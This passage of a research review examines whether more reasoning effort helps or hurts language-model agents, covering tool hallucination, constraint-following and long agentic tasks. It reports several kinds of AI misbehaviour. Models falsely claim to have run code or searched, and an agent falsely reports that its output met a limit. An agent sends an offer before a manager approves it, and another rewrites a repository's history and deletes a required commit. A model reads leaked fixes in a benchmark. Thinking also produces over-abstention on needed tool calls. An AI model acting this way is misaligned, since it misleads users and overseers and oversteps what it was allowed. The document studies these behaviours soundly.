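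The other five pairs mix the effects of thinking and training. The top row is especially hard to interpret because DeepSeek-AI built its distilled 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, not from the general assistant in the comparison. Some of the 40-point gap with no tool may have existed before distillation.

### Was it the thinking or the training?

Yin and colleagues tested the claim about reasoning most directly by repeating the training on tool tasks without letting the model think. The no-tool hallucination rate was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training without thinking and 90.2% after training with it. The smaller rise would happen by chance about one time in ten. They conclude that reasoning, not reinforcement learning in general, is responsible.

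However, the version that thought also learned the task better, ending with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28 for the other. Since hallucination had risen along with reward in the original run, some of the 49-point gap may reflect more successful training. A fairer comparison would use the thinking version from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so this test would take little extra work.

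The published examples also suggest that the damage doesn't depend on thinking during the request, because the trained models' responses shown for the no-tool condition contain no thinking. When a user asked for a $500 transfer between two accounts, the tool-trained model's response began with a line of Python and stated that the call would transfer the money. If those examples are typical, the 90.2% rate reflects behavior learned in training, which switching thinking off afterwards would not remove.

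After the training, the model's accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn conversations rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Its IFEval score fell by only 2.6 points, compared with around 20 points in many models trained to imitate long chains of thought, so a general failure to follow instructions can't explain a 55-point rise in hallucination. The model had become better at calling tools but much worse at recognising when not to call them. BFCL's multi-turn score is poorly suited to detecting the second change because, as Liu and Han found, its scorer skips the turn where a model should ask for what is missing.

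### Did the prompts push models to call?

In the no-tool condition, the system prompt is just "You are a helpful assistant." It neither encourages tool calls nor tells the model that it has no tools, and the user then orders it to use one by name. A model could reasonably infer from the request that the tool exists. Every model gets the same prompts, so this can raise all the rates, but it doesn't explain why some rose more than others.

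The irrelevant-tool prompt encourages tool calls by telling the model that it needs to "conduct function calling to get the information or perform the actions if needed". It also explains how to format a call and a final answer. "If needed" allows the model not to call the tool, but the prompt gives no instructions for a request that the tool can't meet. This probably helps explain why Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, failed on 36.2% of these requests but only 4.1% of the no-tool ones, even though the no-tool requests explicitly name a tool that is missing.

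The prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ. The reasoning version tells the model to think first "and then conduct function calling", which makes a call sound like the natural next step. If Qwen3 received this version with thinking on and the other with thinking off, the comparison changed the wording as well as the mode. The difference in wording is slight and seems unlikely to account for all 61 of Qwen3-8B's extra failures, but the one large effect between modes of the same model weights did occur under the prompt that encourages calls.

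Prompt wording explains much less of the tool-trained model's behavior. Adding a line that forbade calling tools that weren't provided lowered its no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

### A study in which thinking reduced over-calling

The opposite result comes from Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. The study is mainly about detecting tool errors from a model's internal activity, but it includes a comparison of Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. The model received some requests that no available tool could meet and others that needed an available tool. Ke and colleagues also tried three styles of system prompt: a short guarded one, a neutral one, and an emphatic one that spelled out when the model must not call. These are the error rates, in percent:

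| System prompt | Over-calling, thinking off | Over-calling, thinking on | Missed calls, thinking off | Missed calls, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 0.7 | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| Emphatic | 26.0 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 20.2 |

Thinking nearly eliminated over-calling under all three prompts, but it also raised missed calls by about 2 points under the neutral prompt and 13 under the guarded one. Ke and colleagues describe this as a bias toward abstention, meaning that thinking made the model less willing to call a tool whether or not the request needed one.

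Under the guarded prompt, whether thinking reduces total errors depends on how many requests need an available tool. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests need one and 10 have no suitable tool. The model would make about 6 errors without thinking and 14 with it, because the missed calls that thinking adds outnumber the unsuitable calls it prevents. If the requests were split evenly, it would make about 19 errors without thinking and 9 with it. If both kinds of error are equally serious, thinking is better when fewer than roughly 72% of requests need a tool. Under the neutral prompt, thinking reduces total errors in both examples.

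Yin and colleagues' benchmark can't show this trade-off, because none of its requests can be met with a tool.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the two results mostly concern different conditions. Ke and colleagues also measured how often six models made each kind of error without thinking, using a neutral prompt. These are the results in percent, before any attempt to correct the models:

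| Model | Called a tool when none was offered | Called an irrelevant tool | Made the call when one was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4 | 7.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 | 1.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1 | 1.1 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0 | 1.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 22.8 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

Almost all of Qwen3-4B's over-calling came from requests with no tool available, so the improvement from thinking must have come from those requests too. The model called an irrelevant tool on only one of 89 requests, so thinking could barely reduce that kind of error. The clear increase that Yin and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B came from irrelevant tools. With thinking off and no tool available, their two Qwen3 models failed on only 4% to 5% of requests, so thinking could not have reduced those failures by much.

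Qwen3-4B also had the highest no-tool rate of the six, and the rates within the Qwen3 family vary erratically with model size. Comparing thinking on and off in this one model is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the family.

The two studies still report very different results for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. It misused an irrelevant tool or otherwise hallucinated on 36.2% of Yin and colleagues' requests, but called an irrelevant tool on 1.1% of Ke and colleagues' requests. The requests may be similar. The later study drew its requests for the Qwen3 models from a pool of 1,184, exactly four times 296, and uses the same abbreviations for the two conditions. If the requests overlap, most of the gap must come from the system prompts and the scoring.

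Differences in scoring may well explain why the results differ. Ke and colleagues used a program to look for a tool call in the text after the thinking, and counted any call as an error when no tool applied. The judge in *The Reasoning Trap* also flags answers that contain no call but state an invented result. If a model with thinking on stopped calling a nonexistent restaurant tool and made up the address instead, it would pass the program's check but the judge would flag it. Thinking could therefore reduce over-calling and still leave the user with just as many false answers.

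The judge may also have read the model's thinking. In the published version of the vehicle example, the flagged response contains only the model's thoughts about sensor calibration and no tool call, though the table may have left the call out. If the judge saw the thinking in Qwen3's responses, turning thinking on gave the judge more text in which to find a hallucination. Ke and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring any tool that the model mentioned only in its thinking.

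A limit on response length is a less likely explanation. Ke and colleagues capped sampled responses at 512 tokens, and Qwen3 models used about 750 on a typical tool request in Song and colleagues' tests. A response cut off during its thinking would contain no call and look like abstention. However, nearly all responses finished their thinking. The model also made about 80% of the calls it needed to, so cut-offs at a similar rate could not have reduced over-calling from 30% to below 1%.

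Differences in prompts and scoring therefore seem most likely to explain the conflict. Scoring one set of Qwen3 responses with both methods, using the same system prompt and with thinking on and off, would show how much each contributes. For now, there is good evidence that thinking can make Qwen3-4B less likely to call tools, and weaker evidence that it makes Qwen3-8B more likely to misrepresent what its tools can do.

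### False claims of tool use in deployed models

A model can also claim to have used a tool when it hasn't called one. In 2025, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

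Other companies' models do this as well. The *FlagEval Findings Report* tested models on 39 obscure factual questions, four times each, without web search. A language model then checked their thinking for claims to have searched. It found them in 40.4% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figure was 6.5% or lower for every other model checked, and zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Where Gemini had answered wrongly, the FlagEval team confirmed that most of the information supposedly found on the web was fabricated.

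Gemini's false claims were much rarer on word puzzles and college coursework, at 5% or less for searches and other tools. These claims seem to appear mainly where a search would be useful. In one puzzle, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking included a claim that it had written a program to test possible answers, and still reached the wrong answer. The final response gave the correct answer, which had not appeared in the thinking.

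These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about reasoning. Google provides only summaries of Gemini's thinking, so the team couldn't check the original text. Because the team looked for the claims in the thinking, there is no comparable rate for the same models with thinking off.

The same questions do give a fairer comparison of how often models answered that they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 14.7% of the time with thinking on, up from 7.7% with it off. When only the thinking version declined to answer, its reasoning usually began with a note that it might need to search for the information. This resembles the caution that Ke and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 3.2% to zero with thinking on. With only 39 questions, these changes amount to about three questions per run for Claude and one for Gemini, but they don't support the idea that thinking makes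 every model more likely to bluff.

Later OpenAI models show that false claims can become much rarer without giving up reasoning. OpenAI trained the thinking version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some of these tasks, a web browser or other tool was switched off or returned errors. The company then measured how often each model's response misrepresented its reasoning or its actions:

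| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47 | 17 |
| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87 | 9 |

Both models reason before they answer, so the improvement must come from other differences between them, and the new training is an obvious candidate. The improvement may not carry over fully to unfamiliar situations, because all three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable and underspecified questions developed outside the company, the rate of correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. The 11% rate with broken tools is also still high for an agent that calls tools all day, since tools often fail in normal use.

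OpenAI repeated its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026 and added a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model actually called an existing tool, but for the wrong reason.

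## Does more reasoning effort still hurt current agents on long tasks?

In most comparisons from 2026, raising an agent's reasoning effort improved its overall score or left it about the same. Two models did clearly worse. One looked at less of its surroundings, and the other ran out of steps. Higher effort can also make particular decisions worse even as the overall score rises, and it usually costs more.

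### The evidence from 2025

In early 2025, Cuadron and colleagues reported in *The Danger of Overthinking* that agents that deliberated instead of acting solved fewer software tasks. But agents may deliberate longer on tasks they would fail anyway, so a better test is to run the same model at different effort settings.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in four models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 were run both without thinking and with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, and OpenAI's o4-mini was run at low and high effort. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

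The paper's abstract describes this result as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeats that claim in its review of earlier work. But the 21 of 36 runs counted include any in which accuracy stayed the same. If three of them were ties, accuracy fell in only 18 runs, which isn't a majority, and ties are likely on small benchmarks such as tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. Even without ties, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about four times in ten if effort made no difference. The result shows that extra effort didn't reliably improve agents in 2025, but it doesn't show that extra effort usually harmed them.

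### Coding agents in 2026

Sun and colleagues ran their own experiments on eight newer models. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a command-line terminal, and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, where it changes a real code repository to fix a problem. Each model attempted each task once at every effort setting. The table gives the percentage solved at the lowest setting that includes thinking and at the highest setting tested:

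| Model | Terminal, lowest | Terminal, highest | Repository, lowest | Repository, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4 | 70.8 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
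| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 69.7 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Each fall was three to five tasks, while the largest gain, for GPT-5.6 Luna in the terminal, was 19 tasks.

The repository scores come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, the repository's history could contain the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings, so the earlier gain probably came from reading the fix more often.

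Turning thinking off did less harm than you might expect from the table, so it shouldn't be treated as simply the lowest effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 terminal tasks with thinking off, as many as at its highest effort, but only 51 at low effort. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, did best in the terminal with thinking off.

A model's total score can also rise with effort even though it fails some tasks it solved at lower effort. All eight models failed some terminal tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. From its second-highest setting to its highest, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

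### How many lost tasks would chance produce?

An agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once, even if nobody changes a setting. Let $p$ be its chance of solving a task, and suppose effort has no effect on it. The chance that the agent solves the task at the lower setting and fails it at the higher one is

$$P(\text{lost}) = p(1-p)$$

If an agent solves a task half the time at either effort setting, there is a 25% chance that it solves the task in a run at the lower setting and fails it in a run at the higher one. An agent that always solves 60 of 89 tasks, solves 20 half the time, and never solves the other 9 would average 70 solved tasks at either setting. On average, it would also fail 5 tasks at the higher setting that it solved at the lower one, and solve 5 that it failed at the lower one.

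An agent can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, even when higher effort doesn't reduce its chance of success on any task. If higher effort raises that chance from 50% to 70% on all 20 uncertain tasks, the average number of tasks solved rises from 70 to 74. But if the runs are independent, an average of $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 3$ tasks solved at lower effort still fail at higher effort.

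Real agents vary about this much. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three times at its highest effort on simulated office tasks. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, the model passed 47 every time, failed 15 every time and had mixed results on 32. If we pick two of the three runs in random order, each of those 32 tasks has a one-in-three chance of being passed in the first and failed in the second. About 11 of the 94 tasks would therefore look "lost" between two runs at the same setting. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 8 of 89, which is well within what chance would produce, although the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

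Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, counting a task as solved if any of its four runs at a given setting passed. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from its high setting to the next one up, it solved 7 tasks it had failed before and failed 12 it had solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

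Taking the best of four runs doesn't remove the problem either. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four runs and a 41% chance of never solving it. Even if its ability were the same at both effort settings, it would solve the task at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 24% of the time. To show that more effort harms performance on a particular task, researchers would have to compare pass rates over many runs at both settings.

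### Teamwork, computer use and office work

Three other tests from 2026 compare effort settings on tasks where an agent has to deal with other people or agents. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, put models in small teams where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork. They ran each test three times and scored a model only on tasks that it could solve alone. Six models ran at both their lightest reasoning setting and high effort:

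| Model | Lightest setting | High effort | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened | Cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | 41 | 22 | 3.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | 27 | 13 | 4.3× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | 33 | 10 | 4.4× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 36 | 17 | 4.8× |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 40 | 29 | 2.9× |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.0× |

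The first four gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but Sonnet 5.5's could be. Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall would happen by chance about one time in 50. These results are the best evidence here on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they favour higher effort for all three.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents that receive conflicting reports from other agents, such as a claim that a failing software release is healthy. The agent has to check files and screenshots to find out which report is right, then correct the problem. Lai and colleagues ran ten models on 600 tasks at low, medium and high effort, with one scored run per task and a limit of 20 steps. From low to high effort, five models improved significantly, four did not change significantly and one got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gain, from 13.8% to 20.8%, while Gemini 3.5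 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%.

In the same data, more effort within a single model was much more likely to help than to hurt. Across the ten models, though, those that used more thinking tokens tended to pass fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. The weaker models in this test happened to think more, so comparing models makes thinking look harmful.

In the office test, Barres and colleagues gave each agent a simulated working day with coworkers, email and a calendar. They ran nine models at two effort levels, three times on each of 100 tasks. The benchmark has 566 checks, which each require or forbid an action. With higher effort, the pass rate on checks that required an action rose from 82.1% to 87.5%, and all nine models improved. On checks that forbade one, it rose from 72.1% to 74.9%, and eight of the nine improved.

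### Worse decisions

The clearest case of more effort making decisions worse is in Wu and colleagues' negotiation tasks. The agent has to divide resources with a teammate so that the team gets the most value, while the teammate demands a different split and threatens to leave. All six models scored lower on these tasks at high effort, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the teammate in 90% of runs at its lightest setting and 96% at high effort. Among runs matched by task and random seed, the agent gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs and only at the lighter setting in 37, which is unlikely to be chance.

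It's less clear that giving in was a bad decision. In one task based on a real negotiation over camping supplies, the best split was worth 39 points to the team. Opus 5.5 proposed it, then accepted a split worth 37 when the teammate threatened to walk away. The benchmark gives no credit for giving in like this, but half credit to an agent that holds firm without getting the best deal. Across 18 models at their lightest settings, agents that gave in reached an agreement 97% of the time, compared with 61% for agents that held firm for half credit. The agreements the two groups reached were about equally good. Higher effort seems to have made the agents more accommodating, and the benchmark penalises this more heavily than the practical harm would justify.

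In office work, by contrast, more reasoning effort didn't make agents overstep more often, but it did little to stop them. Failures to act fell by 30%, while failures to hold back fell by 10%. The gap between the two improvements is 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.0), so its size is uncertain. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra played a television programming director who had to move an advertiser's show. At its highest effort, it did everything correctly in one run out of three. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email.

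This is almost the reverse of what thinking did to Qwen3-4B. The office agents became more likely to take necessary actions, while Qwen3-4B became less likely to call any tool, including the ones it needed. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, since declining to call an unavailable tool takes much less judgement than recognising that a colleague has to approve an email.

Coding agents also made some poor decisions at high effort. In a task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more often at its highest effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the official check found that it didn't. Its low-effort run passed. Each example compares only two runs, so neither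 can show that effort caused the mistake, but they do show that an agent can check its work carefully and still miss a requirement.

### Too few useful actions

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the teamwork test fell mostly because the agent did less. In the tasks that test initiative, the team needs something done that nobody has been assigned to do. For example, a supplier may announce a price rise just before a colleague on leave was due to place an order. The agent will notice the problem only if it looks through the team's shared files and messages. On 28 such tasks, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% at the lighter setting to 27% at high effort.

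At high effort, Kimi wrote 26% more tokens per run in these tasks but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace, and in its failed runs it never mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that Kimi hadn't noticed it, which fits the drop in tool calls. The other five models all did better on initiative at high effort, so this fault is specific to Kimi rather than a general effect of thinking.

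Gemini 3.5 Flash failed differently in Lai and colleagues' test. Each step in that test is an action, so longer thinking doesn't itself use up steps. At high effort, the model averaged 19.7 of the 20 allowed actions per task, but about half of them were reading files or searching messages. It created or edited only 0.31 files per task, compared with 0.9 to 1.4 for the other nine models. Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive reasoning loops, in which the model kept gathering information and repeating commands until it reached the limit.

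They then repeated the high-effort runs for some models with 40 steps. The first two columns and the last give the percentage of tasks passed, and the middle two give the percentage that ended at the 20-step limit:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Hit limit, low | Hit limit, high | High effort, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 21.3 |
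| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 40.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | 3.0 | 38.7 | 89.2 | 13.0 |

With a limit of 40 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort recovered to 13.0%, about its score at low effort with a limit of 20. It still hit the limit on 44% of tasks, so the extra steps removed the loss but didn't make high effort worthwhile.

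The results for the other two Gemini Flash models are more encouraging. With 20 steps, higher effort seemed to make no difference for either model, but both hit the limit far more often at high effort. With 40 steps, their high-effort scores rose by about 7 points. Lai and colleagues don't report low-effort runs with 40 steps, but those had little room to improve. At low effort, Gemini 3.7 Flash had hit the limit on only 3% of tasks. If extra steps had led to success on all of those tasks, its score would have been 23.5%, still below its 27.2% at high effort. This suggests that the 20-step limit hid a real benefit from thinking, though the calculation isn't conclusive because the agents know their limit and might use a longer one differently.

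Limits on time and money can have the same effect. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a fixed time, and Sun and colleagues' repository test counts a run as a failure if it costs more than $5, even if the code passes. A slower or more expensive agent could therefore reach a correct solution and still fail the task. Removing the limits would give a better measure of an agent's judgement, but the test would be less like normal use, where people run out of time and money.

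### The same result at a higher cost

Many agents cost more to run at high effort, even on tasks they can solve at lower effort. Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On those from the original repository test, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at its highest, a factor of about 4.5. On terminal tasks, the cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model was by a factor of 42.

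Thinking tokens explain only part of the extra cost of higher effort. GPT-5.6 Sol made 28.4 model calls per repository task at its highest effort, compared with 14.7 at low effort. Each call resends the growing history of the task, and the user pays for that text again. In the DeepSWE results, these input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost.

Some of the extra calls check work that is already correct. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, so checking can be worthwhile. But on terminal tasks, higher effort mostly added checks where Claude Sonnet 5 could pass without them. Its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both low and high effort, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

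On the computer-use test, Claude Opus 5 passed 1.7 percentage points more tasks at high effort than at low effort, but its average cost per solved task rose from $13.11 to $17.42. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also solved far fewer tasks, the cost rose from $6.75 to $39.54.

Waiting adds to these costs if a person sits idle while the agent works. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, the $1.24 repository task costs $4.62 in total. People often do something else while an agent runs, so the real cost is usually lower.

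Turning thinking off doesn't reliably save money, because an agent may then need more attempts. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with thinking off.

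## What might cause the loss?

No single cause accounts for all of these losses. Training experiments fairly strongly support two explanations: supervised training makes models forget, and training that never rewards them for declining to act leads them to act when they shouldn't. Explanations based on a model's internal workings are less certain because most of their evidence is correlational.

### Does thinking draw attention away from the constraint?

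When a language model generates a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes. These weights add up to 1. According to the dilution explanation, thinking fills the context with other text, so less weight falls on the constraint while the model generates its answer. If that is right, the model should violate a constraint more often when the constraint loses more attention, and restoring the attention should restore compliance.

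Li and colleagues tried to measure this. They had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that state a constraint. Let $C$ be the set of those tokens, and let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the layer's attention heads (units that each compute their own weights). Constraint attention is then

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

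Let $\bar{\beta}$ be a layer's average constraint attention over all the tokens of the answer. Li and colleagues compared a direct answer with one that followed prompted reasoning:

$$\Delta\beta = \bar{\beta}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

In most cases $\Delta\beta$ was positive, so constraint attention was lower after reasoning. On average, it dropped more when reasoning made the result worse than when reasoning improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. The plots cover two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

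The formula makes some drop almost inevitable. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over all tokens in its context. At the start of a direct answer, each constraint token gets a weight of 0.01. After 300 tokens of thinking, it gets 0.0025, a 75% drop, even though the model still gives the constraint tokens as much attention as any others. We can therefore learn very little from a positive $\Delta\beta$ alone.

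The difference in attention between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but answer length could explain it too. Longer answers lower the average attention in the same way, and they accounted for much of Qwen3's loss on precision constraints. If a model adds an explanation containing a comma, it breaks a comma ban and also lowers the measured attention. The measure also counts only attention to prompt tokens, so it misses any attention to a copy of the rule that the model wrote in its thinking.

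If dilution caused the loss, more thinking should also do more harm, but Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of thinking and the change in score.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that models attended more to constraints in failed answers than in successful ones. The researchers took problems that a model had already solved, added five constraints that its solution already met, such as its length or a keyword it contained, and ran the model again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, solving 91.4% of the problems again, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.4%. The constraints don't explain all of these failures, because six models still had about half as many failures on mathematics problems when the researchers reworded the problems to the same length without adding constraints.

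To measure attention to the constraints, Qi and colleagues found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention at each step. They divided the constraints' share of that set by the constraints' share of the whole context. If constraints make up 10% of the set and 5% of the context, the score is 2. They then averaged the scores over all heads in the last four layers. Across seven models working on mathematics, failed responses scored higher than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened toward the end.

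"Failed" here means the model got the mathematics wrong, not that it broke a constraint. In a related test with required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. The two attention studies can therefore both be right, since too little attention to a comma ban may lead a model to use a comma, and too much may lead it to make arithmetic errors.

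Response length may also bias this second measure, but in the opposite direction. As a response grows, the constraints make up a smaller share of the context, so a head's score rises even if its attention to them stays constant. If the failed solutions were longer, they could score higher for that reason alone.

Changing a model's attention directly is a better test. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adds a constant $b$ to the attention scores of instruction tokens before the model turns the scores into weights. This multiplies the weight of those tokens relative to others by $e^b$, or about 2.7 when $b$ is 1. Across 15 tasks, the method matched or beat prompting and other ways of steering a model, but too large a boost could suppress information the model needed for the task. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large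 Language Models* (2025) adjusts the balance of attention between the overall goal and the current step during long reasoning, and reports that this contributes significantly to task performance.

Attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it, but neither experiment shows that thinking breaks constraints by reducing that attention. A direct test would take constraints that Qwen3 breaks only with thinking on, give them as much attention as they get with thinking off, and check whether the failures disappear. A cruder test is to repeat the instruction after the thinking. This helped three models in Fu and colleagues' mathematics tests, but made tool calls worse after 256 tokens of reasoning in *Brief Is Better*.

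### Does the model know the rule and break it anyway?

A model can also consider a rule in its thinking and still fail to follow it, as Qwen3-1.7B did when it planned 300 words of poetry and wrote 247. If many failures are like this, the amount of thinking a model devotes to a rule should be a poor predictor of whether its answer obeys it.

Senthil Kumar tested this by splitting each Qwen3 model's thinking into overlapping windows of text. A small model built for search ranking scored how relevant each window was to a description of the constraint, and the highest score became the trace relevance. As a check, the real constraint scored higher than one borrowed from another prompt in 49 of 50 cases. The table uses the same three groups of constraints as Senthil Kumar's comparison of thinking on and off:

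| Group | Average trace relevance | Correlation with meeting the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.8 | +0.15 |
| Planning | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Precision | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Even a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in compliance. For planning constraints, relevance was highest, at 2.82, in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a failure, and averaged 0.99 where the model passed in both modes. In those 39 cases, at least, the model doesn't seem to have overlooked the rule.

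This measure detects whether the reasoning discusses a constraint, but not whether the plan is sound, so "I must avoid commas" and "the comma ban doesn't apply here" could both score highly. A model may also write more about a constraint that is difficult for it, in which case high relevance would be a sign of trouble. For precision constraints, the result depends on how text similarity is measured, and a different measure gave a correlation of +0.21 instead of −0.05. The scores are consistent with a gap between knowing a constraint and following it, but we can't use them to determine how many failures that gap causes.

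Senthil Kumar also investigated whether some flips begin before the model has generated any thinking. The method, called activation patching, copies part of a successful run into a failed one:

1. Choose a constraint that the model meets in one mode and breaks in the other.
2. Run the prompt in the passing mode and save what each layer computes while reading it.
3. Run the prompt in the failing mode, but replace the output of one component in one layer with the saved version.
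4. Let the model generate a full response, and check whether it now meets the constraint.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for both main components, the attention heads and the MLP (a part of each layer that processes every token separately).

Of the 156 precision flips, 52% were restored by at least one patch, compared with 31% of the 59 planning flips. Averaged over all patches, the gap between the two groups grew from 8 points in the 1.7B model to about 30 in the 14B model. Senthil Kumar interprets this to mean that planning gains depend more on work done during the thinking, while the information needed for precision constraints can more often be recovered from how the model reads the prompt. If so, cutting the thinking short might not fix many precision failures.

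But the patches may not have changed anything. Qwen3's standard method for turning thinking off adds an empty thinking block after the user's request. The model processes text from left to right, so everything before that block should produce the same internal outputs in both modes. The patches covered positions only up to the end of the shorter prompt. If the study used the standard method, those positions all came before the block, and each patch replaced an output with an identical one. The restored flips would then need another explanation, such as tiny rounding differences between runs, which can change how a long generation turns out.

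Some of the results fit this possibility. Senthil Kumar's choice of component to patch made almost no difference, and the gap between the groups was much the same in early and late layers. Restoration was also more common for precision constraints, where the model had to regenerate its thinking as well as its answer and so had more chances to diverge. A simple control would be to patch the failed run with its own outputs, which should restore nothing. If it restored a similar share of flips, the patching results would not show where the failures begin.

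### Do changed representations explain tool hallucination?

Training a model on one kind of task can change its behaviour on others because the same weights handle all of them. Yin and colleagues looked for this effect inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on GSM8K arithmetic had made it hallucinate tools more often.

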